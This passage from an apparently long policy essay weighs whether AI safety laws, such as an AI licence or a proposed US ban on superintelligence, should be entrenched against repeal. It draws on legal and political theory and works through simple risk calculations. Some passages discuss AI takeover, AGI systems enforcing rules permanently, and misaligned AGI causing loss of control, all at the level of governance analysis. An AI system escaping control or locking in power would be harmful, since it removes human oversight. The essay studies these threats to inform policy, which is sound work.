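Supporters could reply that this weighing assumes lawmakers will do it competently. If later lawmakers are predictably biased, a strict rule may do better than their judgement. This is an argument for precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices because one expects to choose badly. The legal scholar Vincent Blasi defended strict free-speech rules by arguing that judges should design them for periods when intolerance is at its worst. An AI rule could likewise be designed for the years when officials are most complacent or companies lobby hardest.

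Vermeule answers that bias can favour precautions as well as oppose them. Officials who are too optimistic about doing nothing may be just as optimistic about their own regulations. Judges may be so afraid of a future panic that they refuse to allow sensible exceptions, a condition he calls "phobophobia". And people often write constitutions soon after a shocking abuse, when they will accept almost any sacrifice to prevent another. A majority that entrenched an AI rule within months of the Hugging Face break-in might be making that mistake. Vermeule objects to counting the biases on only one side, but he allows that a full count could still favour a precautionary rule.

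This answer works well for optimism and lurid news but less well for racing, which doesn't depend on anyone misjudging the danger. There is also no obvious race in the other direction, in which governments add safeguards because a rival has. A fair count could therefore still favour entrenchment. But a racing government also has the strongest motive to evade the barrier, which brings back the problem of futility.

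Turley (2015), in *A Fox in the Hedges*, complains that Vermeule never properly defines the risks lawmakers should weigh or how much each should count, and that neutral-sounding talk of risk can hide the bias of whoever does the weighing. Turley adds that Hirschman described futility, jeopardy and perversity as stock arguments against reform, which are easy to make and often unconvincing. In Turley's view, Vermeule's versions of these arguments sometimes give merely possible outcomes the same weight as likely ones.

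That criticism fairly applies to the argument that an AI licence could provoke a backlash. People can imagine a backlash against any rule, so anyone who cites the possibility as a reason against entrenchment should estimate how likely it is. The criticism applies equally to maximin, which ignores likelihood by design.

Turley also argues that if some risks threaten the existence of the constitutional system, an approach that trades them off against ordinary risks "hardly seems optimal". He has in mind the growth of presidential power, but supporters of entrenchment could say the same about extinction. Their reply would be strong if a wrongful repeal were the only thing that could lead to extinction.

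### How much a worst case can count

Lawmakers can still give worst cases extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to support versions of the precautionary principle that give worst cases "more but not exclusive attention". It bases them on avoiding risk, which it treats as a better foundation than a dislike of unknown probabilities. A legislator who accepts the survey's 5 per cent could therefore be more cautious than expected value requires.

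The earlier break-even example shows what extra weight can do. Let g be the chance that wrongful retention also leads to extinction, and suppose a legislator counts each death in an extinction as W ordinary deaths. Entrenchment is then worthwhile if

h > 1.5 × (0.00125 ÷ W + g)

As before, h is the chance that a wrongful repeal ends in catastrophe before anyone corrects it. In that example, entrenchment raised the chance of wrongful retention by 1.5 times as much as it lowered the chance of wrongful repeal, and wrongful retention led to the loss of 0.00125 times as many lives as extinction. The table gives the lowest h that justifies entrenchment.

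| Weight on deaths in an extinction (W) | g = 0 | g = 0.1% | g = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19% | 0.34% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.019% | 0.17% | 1.52% |
| 100 | 0.0019% | 0.15% | 1.50% |

If wrongful retention can never lead to extinction, a legislator who weighs extinction heavily enough will favour entrenchment at almost any value of h. If g is 0.1 per cent, no weight can bring the break-even point below 0.15 per cent. If g is 1 per cent, a hundredfold weight hardly changes anything, because it makes both mistakes look worse by nearly the same factor.

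## The case for keeping safeguards open to correction

A legislator who sets g at zero assumes that a bad AI rule can never cost humanity its future, however long it lasts. Opponents of entrenchment dispute this. They treat the power to correct a rule as a safeguard in its own right, and their argument has five premises:

1. Lawmakers have to write early AI rules without knowing which systems will prove dangerous or which precautions will work.
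2. Some of these rules will therefore be wrong from the start, and others will become wrong as the technology changes.
3. Many of the errors will show only once the rules are in force.
4. Later lawmakers who can revise a rule will repair many of its errors before they do serious harm.
5. Entrenchment makes lawmakers repair fewer errors, or repair them later.

If all five hold, entrenchment both adds and removes protection. Its supporters then have to weigh the errors it preserves against the wrongful repeals it prevents. The argument doesn't show which are worse, so it can't by itself establish that 51 votes should always be enough.

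The first three premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is weaker because a majority with the power to improve a rule can also ruin it, and because nobody can correct a mistake after extinction.

### Popper, Collingridge and Schwartzberg

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper complained that political thinkers had spent too long asking who should rule. He preferred to ask how to design institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers don't do too much damage. He thought democracy's main merit was that it lets people remove a bad government without bloodshed. He also favoured piecemeal reforms, because people can check the results of a small change and reverse it if it fails.

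By this standard, the AI licence needs both well-informed authors and a way for people to get rid of it if those authors were wrong. But Popper's argument doesn't count equally against every kind of entrenchment. A takeover by an AI system would destroy the institutions that let people remove bad rulers, so someone who agrees with Popper might entrench a narrow rule against such a takeover, much as they would entrench regular elections. They would have far less reason to entrench a particular testing method.

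David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described what became known as the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they find out, it is often too deeply embedded to control. Collingridge thought people should respond by making decisions they can easily reverse and correct, and by trying to keep the technology controllable after it has spread, rather than by trying to predict its effects better.

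Laws can create the same dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that controlling a risk requires knowing which interventions would work and being able to make them, and that this ability depends partly on legal authority and political support. Entrenchment reduces that legal authority just as experience with the rule begins to show which interventions would work.

Supporters of entrenchment can also cite Collingridge, who worried about technologies that nobody could control any more. A country that lets AI run its power grid while it waits for better evidence may get the evidence too late. Collingridge's advice, like Pindyck's model, therefore supports acting early with rules that are easy to reverse.

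The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg makes a historical case against entrenchment. The *Introduction* (Schwartzberg, 2007) to *Democracy and Legal Change* describes democrats since ancient Athens as both proud of changing their laws and nervous about it, and says they have sometimes made laws irrevocable to restrain themselves. The book's *Conclusion* finds little reason to believe irrevocable laws save people from their worst impulses. Such laws have often protected "the narrowly instrumental and the manifestly unjust". The US Constitution, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress end the import of slaves.

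Schwartzberg adds that such laws can lead citizens to see the lawmakers who wrote them as infallible, and that at best they move legal change from legislatures to courts. Judges in 2040 might have to decide whether a phrase in an AI rule from 2026 covers a machine that nobody had imagined then.

This history applies most directly to unamendable clauses, because Schwartzberg uses "entrenchment" only for irrevocable laws. A two-thirds rule or a waiting period slows correction but does not prevent it. Also, repealing a law could not have led to human extinction in any of Schwartzberg's four main cases (Athens, seventeenth-century England, the American founding and postwar Germany).

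### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, develop the case for flexibility specifically for AI. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will bring about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what good or harm will come of it, or how best to govern it.
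- A technology with such important civilian and military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology arrives.

They conclude that governments should avoid overregulating now and prepare to regulate well later. Companies would publish their safety policies and confidentially report more sensitive information, such as test results, to a federal agency. Auditors would check that companies followed their own policies, and the law would protect employees who warned the government of a serious danger. Governments would also test models, help companies protect model weights from theft, and hire more experts than they currently need. One suggestion is a reserve corps of private specialists the government could call on in an emergency.

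Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, the other 5 per cent justifies the expense many times over. Supporters of entrenchment reason similarly about small chances of extinction. But Winter and Bullock apply this reasoning only to public money and political effort, and remain wary of harming innovation.

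They oppose detailed early rules mainly because governments have been bad at predicting technology. In 1992, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also warn that regulation tends to be harder to undo than people expect. They reject drug-style licensing for AI at this stage, so they would presumably object to the hypothetical AI licence even if an ordinary statute imposed it.

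They apply the same reasoning to deregulation, because a majority can also lock in the absence of a safeguard. In June 2025, a provision in a budget bill would have stopped American states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. If the provision had passed, Congress probably would not have reversed it or replaced the state laws with anything substantial, because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023).

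Radical optionality requires a government to recognise in time when it should stop preparing and act. As a rough guide, Winter and Bullock prefer the observation that new technologies have typically been good for society in the long run. That observation is less reassuring about extinction, because a single exception to the pattern would be enough to cause it.

Later governments also have to preserve the capacity that earlier ones built. Winter and Bullock estimate that the reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The government abandoned even this after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Supporters of entrenchment can reasonably point out that a later majority can't correct a rule well if an earlier one has got rid of the people who collect the evidence.

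### When a threshold stops tracking danger

Lawmakers can't directly measure how dangerous a model is, so they often regulate something they can measure, such as the computing power or money used to train it. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million, far below California's limit, though that figure leaves out earlier experiments.

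Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Winter and Bullock note that if it had become law, the legislature would have had to pass a new bill to correct a threshold that was only months old. A regulator could have changed the figure much faster. Earlier drafts allowed for that, and Winter and Bullock think lawmakers added the fixed amount to reassure start-ups that the law would reach only very large companies. That certainty has value, and people lose some of it when officials can easily change the rule.

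A simple calculation, original to this report, shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose a threshold works for L years on average before the technology outgrows it, and lawmakers then take T years on average to replace it with one that works. In the long run,

share of time the rule works = L ÷ (L + T)

The repair times in the table are invented.

| How long a threshold works | Regulator repairs it in 3 months | Legislature repairs it in 1 year | Entrenched rule, repair takes 10 years |
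|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 33% | 5% |
| 2 years | 89% | 67% | 17% |
| 10 years | 98% | 91% | 50% |

If thresholds go out of date after two years, an ordinary statute works 67 per cent of the time and an entrenched one 17 per cent. The entrenched statute would then give more protection only if wrongful repeals removed the ordinary one for at least three-quarters of the time. If thresholds last ten years, that figure falls to 45 per cent. Rules that age slowly are therefore better candidates for entrenchment.

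The barrier could block repeals without blocking improvements, though the calculation assumes it blocks both. A two-thirds rule could protect the $100 million threshold from repeal and still allow 51 members to pass a second law covering cheaper models. That law would solve the DeepSeek problem, which is that the old rule covered too little.

It wouldn't help if the old rule covered too much or had to be replaced by a better one. Suppose lawmakers want to replace the spending threshold with tests of what each model can do. The new rule would cover some cheap models and exempt some expensive ones. The 34 members who could block a repeal might call this a weakening of the law, and they would be partly right.

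Lawmakers can also choose the wrong category to regulate. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators update many details, but the statute itself fixes the choice to regulate models rather than, for example, the companies that make them. Adjusting a number would not settle whether a modified model counts as a new one, which Winter and Bullock say is often unclear.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

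Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter safeguard in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and make it American policy to seek similar bans abroad. The ban is meant to be permanent, but a later Congress could repeal it, just as Ohio's legislature could move a "permanently established" county seat.

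Suppose that Congress and 38 states entrenched the ban by putting it and its definition into the Constitution. The definition in the summary covers AI systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones in "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A separate test covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

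Other descriptions of the bill suggest a narrower ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the first test as covering a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders describing a mind "smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control".

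The bill's wording already matters for the models of 2026. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). That term usually means AI that is about as capable as humans at most mental work. A prosecutor could quote Brockman as evidence that Astra passes the "match or exceed" test, but it would be much harder to prove that Astra is smarter than any human and can operate beyond human control.

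The summary also leaves open whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist, and how many tasks make up a broad range. Congress could settle these questions after a few court cases if the definition were in an ordinary statute, but if it were in the Constitution, judges would have to settle them or 38 states would have to agree on better wording.

The bill has a second list of banned systems. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill's sponsors said in their own press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI.

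Schlangen also cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could dispute whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

Someone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous may see this broad reach as the bill's purpose, and that could be a good reason to pass it in 2026. It is a weaker reason to freeze the definition, because human ability changes slowly and a "match or exceed" test will therefore cover more models every year, including any that people have learned to control. A fixed spending limit has the opposite problem, since it misses more of the danger as cheap models improve. By 2036 the human-ability test might cover ordinary hospital software,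 and the new agency couldn't approve that software without breaking the permanent ban, even if it found the software safe.

A frozen definition could also ban a safer method. Suppose in 2032 researchers work out how to build an AI system that finds hidden flaws in other models much better than people can. Such a system would probably need to match humans at many tasks and automate a good deal of AI research. Building it would then be illegal, and developers would have to keep using weaker checks on the models they were still allowed to build.

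If judges read the definition narrowly, the ban could miss dangerous systems. A company might train twenty specialised models, each better than any human in one field, and deny that any of them covered a broad range of tasks. A test based on whether a system could disempower humanity would probably stay useful for longer, because it refers to the danger itself. But that ability is much harder to measure, and officials can't safely check for it by letting a system try.

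Another bill before the same Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines superintelligence differently. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the act would set up a federal testing programme to look for superintelligence, among other things, and its definition refers to operating autonomously for long periods. Casar's own priorities had shifted by November, when he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. His original bill uses that term only once and doesn't define it. Casar thought the narrower bill might attract Republican votes, so the change was probably tactical rather than an admission of error. Still, if Congress had entrenched the September wording at once, Casar would have needed a supermajority to replace it two months later.

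### Development abroad, concentrated power and lost benefits

An entrenched ban could fail even if its definition stayed accurate. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would lower the long-run chance of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would try to prevent this through international agreements and export controls. If ten years of diplomacy failed, the ban might leave the field to less careful developers.

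A majority could then have a good reason to repeal the ban, because other countries would be going ahead anyway. But a government racing to build AI gives the same reason for a wrongful repeal, and a two-thirds rule makes repeal equally difficult in both cases.

Enforcing a ban on AI also takes a lot of power. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the new agency would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". If the government kept advanced systems for its own use, officials might be able to use them against political opponents. Entrenching the agency's powers along with the ban would make it hard for a later majority to take those powers away.

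Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals because of this danger. In their view, the US Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. Yet in a real emergency, the government might need to do some of the same things, such as forcing a company to change a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Bullock (2026) concedes that even their lighter measures could lead to abuse, since an agency with new tools may look for reasons to use them.

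Safeguards can also block benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called the proposed ban a "profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs. Its statement doesn't estimate the size of these benefits. Winter and Bullock draw a comparison with nuclear power. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented if regulation hadn't made it so expensive.

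The nuclear example is a problem for both sides. It suggests that a safety rule can cause a very large number of deaths without a visible disaster. But ordinary majorities could have relaxed much of that regulation and, if Winter and Bullock are right, did not do so in time. The legal power to correct a rule helps only if enough people notice the harm and care about it.

### If AI systems enforce the rules

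Until now, even the strictest laws have depended on people to enforce them. Police officers can refuse orders, and judges can reinterpret old laws. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove many of these limits. He builds on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who call a feature of the world "locked in" when its long-run outcome was once notably uncertain but now only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance.

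MacAskill summarises their argument with the example of a dominant world power that wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could train an AGI to understand the constitution and pursue the goal of enforcing it. It could then put that AGI in charge of the country, or build police and military robots that obeyed the constitution and consulted the AGI in doubtful cases. Storing copies of the AGI's weights in several places would protect it from destruction.

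The AGI might change as it learned, so the government could reload the original version from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could bind each other to a treaty in a similar way if each could verify that the other's police and military systems would follow it. MacAskill thinks both might want this to avoid a war, though they wouldn't necessarily want the treaty to last forever.

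A short period of power could also lead to permanent control. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A strict AI safeguard might provide some of the means to do this, because surveillance that protects people from AI-designed weapons could also protect the government from its opponents.

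If AI systems enforced the "match or exceed" definition this way, a later majority might be unable to change it even with 100 votes out of 100. If the constitution included an amendment procedure, however, the same systems could enforce a later majority's changes just as reliably. The danger comes from combining AI enforcement with a rule that can't be amended. All of this assumes that people can give an AGI the goals they intend. If they can't, putting one in charge of enforcing AI safeguards could cause the loss of control that the safeguards were meant to prevent.

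MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that such extensive control will become possible this century. He also expects uncertainty about how good the future will be to shrink by about a third over that time, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. These are personal judgements, and people who doubt that AGI is coming will put the chance of such control much lower.

### Which errors later people could put right

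The possible failures of an entrenched AI safeguard differ greatly in how permanent they are.

| Kind of error | Examples |
|---|---|
| Recoverable | A threshold misses cheap models, and lawmakers cover them before any harm occurs; a useful product arrives ten years late |
| Irreversible for some people | Patients die while the rule delays a cure; someone spends years in prison because of an outdated definition |
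| Unrecoverable for everyone | Permanent stagnation; a despotism that nobody can remove; a global catastrophe that the rule itself brings about |

Whether an error is recoverable can depend on when people discover it. If a threshold misses a dangerous model, people can still correct the mistake until the model causes a catastrophe.

The unrecoverable errors aren't equally plausible either. A two-thirds rule in one country could hardly cause permanent stagnation, because other countries would continue to develop AI, and their progress would be a strong argument for an amendment. Stagnation would probably require a worldwide ban that no country could leave. A permanent despotism would also require more than a supermajority rule, for instance a government that used AI systems to keep itself in power.

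The rule could cause a catastrophe in less extreme circumstances, since a delay of a few years at the wrong time could be enough. It might block a better way of controlling AI, as in the example of the system that finds hidden flaws, or AI that would have prevented some other disaster. Winter and Bullock mention nuclear war and a global pandemic, and they aren't convinced that AI's potential risks outweigh its potential benefits, even when both are enormous.

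### The dead cannot amend anything

Supporters of entrenchment have a powerful answer to most of these objections: survivors can amend a bad rule, and the dead can't.

The argument for keeping safeguards open to correction is convincing when errors are recoverable. If the worst result of a mistaken licence is that useful software arrives ten years late, people can still amend the law and use the software.

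The answer is also strong when a rule delays a cure. Suppose a new medicine would save 100,000 people a year, and entrenchment delays it by ten years. A million people die, about 0.0125 per cent of the world's population. If entrenchment lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points, it saves more people on average than die from the delay, even without counting future generations. But the million patients can't amend anything either. The case for accepting their deaths depends on how much entrenchment reduces the risk, and it fails if the reduction is smaller than supporters think.

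The answer is weaker when survivors can't amend the rule. Under a two-thirds requirement, they can probably amend it eventually if the harm becomes obvious enough. Under an unamendable clause, they would have to break with the constitution, and under permanent AI enforcement even that might be impossible. Supporters can't excuse a rule's errors by pointing to later amendments if they have made those amendments practically impossible.

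It fails completely if the rule itself leads to extinction. Suppose entrenchment lowers the chance of a wrongful repeal by 20 percentage points, and a wrongful repeal adds a 4 per cent risk of extinction, as in the earlier example with a yearly risk of 1 per cent and a four-year gap. Entrenchment then lowers the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points.

But suppose entrenchment also raises, by 40 percentage points, the chance that an outdated rule keeps a better safety method out of use for ten years. If that method would have cut the yearly risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points, a ten-year delay adds about 2 percentage points of risk. Forty per cent of that is 0.8 percentage points, so entrenchment causes as much risk as it prevents. If lawmakers could admit the new method after two years despite the barrier to repeal, the added risk would be only about 0.16 percentage points,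 and entrenchment would be clearly worthwhile.

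## What gives one majority the right to bind the next

Even if entrenchment lowers the risk of extinction, it doesn't follow that the present majority may impose it. A panel of foreign engineers might write a better AI law than any elected legislature, but nobody thinks that would entitle them to govern the country. The new majority of 55 members could accept every estimate in the case for entrenchment and still ask what gives the other 45 the right to block them.

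### Ulysses and the mast

One answer is that the country is binding itself. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. As Elster recounts in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Spinoza used the story to explain how a king's permanent laws could override the same king's later commands.

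Jon Elster had made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment in an earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, people precommit when they do something now to make a particular later choice more likely. They have to change something outside their own minds, because the weakness they fear would also defeat a resolution. The change must be deliberate, so a smoker precommits by throwing away every cigarette in the house but not by leaving the packet at home by mistake, even if either one gets him through the day without smoking.

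At the time, Elster thought that democracies did something similar with independent central banks and regular elections. A legislature that entrenches an AI licence could likewise argue that it expects a race with a rival country to be hard to resist, so it is binding its own country while everyone is still calm.

In *Ulises revisitado*, Elster later criticised himself for taking the comparison too seriously. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster calls this extreme, but probably closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially acts of self-restraint. For instance, the French constitution of 1791 barred the king, who had no part in making the rule, from stationing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent.

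Another of Elster's examples closely resembles the AI licence. Suppose 51 per cent of the people writing a constitution favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority soon, so they require 67 per cent for any change. Elster sees this as a majority binding a minority, not as self-binding. The 45 members who voted against the licence in 2026 didn't ask to be bound either, and many voters of 2036 were children at the time. Society, as Elster put it, has "neither an ego nor an id", so while one part of a person can plan ahead for the whole, no group in society has a special claim to do that for everyone else.

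He does accept a few cases as real self-binding. Hungary's constitution-makers of 1989–90 deliberately limited their own power by creating a court that could strike down parliament's laws. An AI law would come closer to this model if it restricted the present majority as well as its successors, for instance by letting a court overrule the present government's own exemptions.

### Impaired judgement or honest disagreement

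Even if a country could bind itself, the comparison with Ulysses might fail for another reason, which Waldron gives in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and Kis sets out in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009). Ulysses knows that the song will cloud his judgement, so he can disown in advance whatever he says while he hears it. Citizens who disagree about a policy reason from the evidence they have and reach different conclusions. If 55 members support the licence in 2026 and 55 oppose it in 2028, opinion has shifted, but that doesn't show that the earlier opinion was the country's real one.

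As Estlund explains, Waldron thinks reasonable people disagree about nearly everything in politics, so neither side can win by calling the other irrational. Legislatures may occasionally panic, but panics are temporary, and Waldron thinks a compulsory delay could deal with them while leaving the final decision to a majority.

Waldron also says that the crew only has to carry out an exact order, whereas judges have to interpret a constitution. He compares judges to a friend who holds a drinker's car keys. If the drinker's child falls ill during the party, the friend has to decide what to do, and the drinker's earlier decision no longer determines the outcome. Judges applying an old AI rule to new systems would be in the friend's position.

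A future repeal could resemble Ulysses giving in to the Sirens or an honest disagreement, depending on why the majority wanted it. If two years of tests have caught nothing and members conclude that the tests are useless, they are disagreeing with their predecessors, perhaps with better evidence. If they vote in the week after a rival country unveils a startling new model, they may be panicking, and a delay would probably be enough to guard against that.

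Racing fits neither description well, because a racing government can repeal the licence while seeing the danger clearly. Binding that government does not restrain its rivals, so it helps only if seeing the constraint persuades them to slow down too.

AI-made propaganda is the closest parallel to the Sirens, because the technology that the rule restrains would be distorting voters' judgment. But it may also be influencing the voters of 2026, who can't simply declare their own judgment sound. Ulysses also knew when his danger would end, and his crew could untie him once the ship had passed the island. A two-thirds rule with no end date still binds later majorities after the danger has passed.

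Kis accepts that societies differ from Ulysses in the ways Waldron describes, but replies that the same differences would count against elected legislatures, which Waldron supports. Representatives sometimes vote against what most citizens want, and they follow their own judgement instead of exact instructions. Kis thinks citizens still have good reason to accept legislatures, because they are more likely than a series of referendums to decide correctly. A single voter has almost no chance of deciding a referendum, so it makes little sense to spend weeks studying the question. A representative's vote may well matter, and studying the question is part of the job. People can therefore commit themselves to a more reliable procedure even if, unlike Ulysses, they don't expect to become irrational.

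It is less obvious that a two-thirds rule for repeal is more reliable than a simple majority. Kis discusses the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem that if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, a large group voting by majority will almost always be right. The theorem applies only if the voters' errors are independent. In the table, each of 100 members has a 60 per cent chance of voting the right way, except in the last row, where something misleads them all.

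| Situation | Chance of at least 51 votes for repeal | Chance of at least 67 votes for repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Licence no longer needed, members judge independently | 97% | 9% |
| Licence still needed, members judge independently | 2% | Almost zero |
| Licence still needed, but propaganda makes each member 60% likely to vote for repeal | 97% | 9% |

When members judge independently, the two-thirds rule prevents a mistake they would hardly ever make and blocks most of the repeals that ought to pass. It is a large improvement only in the last row. So Kis's defence of binding procedures doesn't answer Waldron's objection to entrenchment. Supporters of entrenchment still have to show that later members will probably go wrong together, and they can't do that with these numbers.

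### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson raised an older objection in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, where he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have no rights over it. He concluded that a generation could bind itself only for as long as most of its members were alive.

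Jefferson used a French table of 23,994 deaths to calculate how long a majority of adults would stay alive. In a stable population with those lifespans, half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire by then. Under that limit, an AI licensing law passed in 2026 would lapse in 2045, or somewhat later if lawmakers used modern lifespans.

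He also anticipated the reply that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. A power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if majorities could always get their way, he wrote, and in practice factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct them. His argument therefore counts against ordinary permanent statutes as well as entrenched ones. In *Parchment and Obligation*, the law professor Louis Michael Seidman (2012) makes a similar complaint about the whole US Constitution. He sees no reason to obey commands from "people who knew nothing of our world".

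Jefferson's principle leaves room for some AI safeguards that bind future majorities. He objected to laws that outlast the generation that made them, so a barrier to repeal that expired after ten years would pass his test. He also wrote that the living hold the earth in usufruct, which is a right to use property without destroying it. A generation that gambled with human survival would exceed that right.

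Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the living inherit the improvements the dead made as well as the bare earth, so they may owe something in return. Some debts, such as money borrowed to repel an invader, also benefit people who aren't born yet. He held that the burdens passed down should not exceed the benefits. An AI licence would easily meet this condition if it prevented extinction but would fail it if it only delayed medicines, so the condition can't settle the matter without evidence that the licence works.

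Madison also worried that as laws approached their expiry date, property rights would be in doubt and people would fight over whether to renew the laws. He preferred to say that the living tacitly consent to old laws unless they show that they object.

Tacit consent can explain why the licence stays in force while nobody challenges it, but not why it should survive a vote in which 55 of 100 members openly reject it. To explain that, supporters need another of Madison's points. He denied that nature gives 51 people the right to rule 49, and argued that majority rule rests on an agreement people made for convenience, when they could have agreed to require a larger share. On this view, 51 votes need not always be enough, but the new majority can still ask when anyone agreed to require 67 for this subject.

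### Rules that make self-government possible

If majority rule depends on an earlier agreement, some limits on majorities may help make their rule possible. Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, developed this idea in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), which opens with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to chain itself for the future. A group can't decide anything together until it has settled who may vote and how to count the votes. If people reopened those rules at every meeting, they would never get to the agenda. By protecting the rules, constitution-makers therefore give later generations a power they would otherwise lack. Holmes compares such rules to grammar, which lets people talk to one another.

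Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, thinks the Ulysses comparison also fails here. Ulysses was already the captain of an obedient crew when he gave his order, but a people with no decision rules can't order anyone to do anything.

According to Kis, Waldron replies that choosing a procedure isn't precommitment, because any decision that follows the procedure is valid, whatever its content. An AI licence rules out particular decisions, so on Waldron's view it would need a different defence from the one used for voting rules.

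Supporters of entrenchment can reply that future majorities can vote only if they exist. If a legislature repealed the licence and thereby caused extinction, it would bind its successors more completely than any two-thirds rule could. Leaving the question to the majority of 2028 is therefore not neutral towards later majorities.

This can be quantified even for someone who values only the power of later majorities to decide. In an earlier example, entrenchment prevented enough wrongful repeals to lower the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points, which on average preserves 0.8 per cent of everything later majorities would have decided. If AI licensing is 0.1 per cent of what they decide, taking it away from simple majorities removes less of their power than it preserves. But if AI becomes involved in a tenth of government business, a broad entrenched rule could remove up to 10 per cent,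 so this reasoning supports narrow rules much better than broad ones.

It also covers permanent disempowerment, since people whose votes no longer affect anything aren't governing themselves. It doesn't cover the disease that kills 50 million people, because the survivors could still meet and change the law.

In a gradual loss of control, no single step ends self-government, so lawmakers can't use Holmes's argument to decide which step to forbid. If they forbade every use of AI in government, they would take away many of the decisions they meant to protect.

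People could count almost anything as a precondition for democracy. Voters also need food, schooling and reliable news, and theorists who disagree about what democracy is will list different preconditions. A stricter test is whether people could still vote to change course after the loss. They could after most disasters, but not after extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Even then, Holmes's argument justifies protecting human survival more clearly than protecting this licence. A majority that cancels elections knows it is ending self-government, whereas a majority that repeals the licence expects to be alive for the next election. It disagrees with its predecessors about whether the tests do any good, which is the kind of disagreement Waldron had in mind.

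### Whether a statute can do the binding

American lawyers have debated a narrower question, whether a legislature may entrench a rule by ordinary statute. Posner and Vermeule think it may, and they describe several uses for that power. Lenders might charge a government less if a bare majority couldn't cancel its debts. A country that wanted to signal its resolve to an enemy could pass a large military budget and require a two-thirds vote to cut it. Without that option, it might send the same signal by stationing troops abroad, which later majorities might like even less. An entrenched AI law could also be a signal, since a rival government has more reason to slow down if it expects the law to survive the next election.

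The usual objection to entrenchment is that every legislature has equal authority, so none may bind the next. Posner and Vermeule reply that a rule allowing each legislature to bind its successors treats them all equally. They compare entrenchment to a sunset clause, a widely accepted device that ends a law on a set date. The clause stops a later legislature from keeping the law by doing nothing, just as entrenchment stops it from ending the law by voting. This parallel is weaker than it looks, because a simple majority can pass an expired law again but can't repeal an entrenched one.

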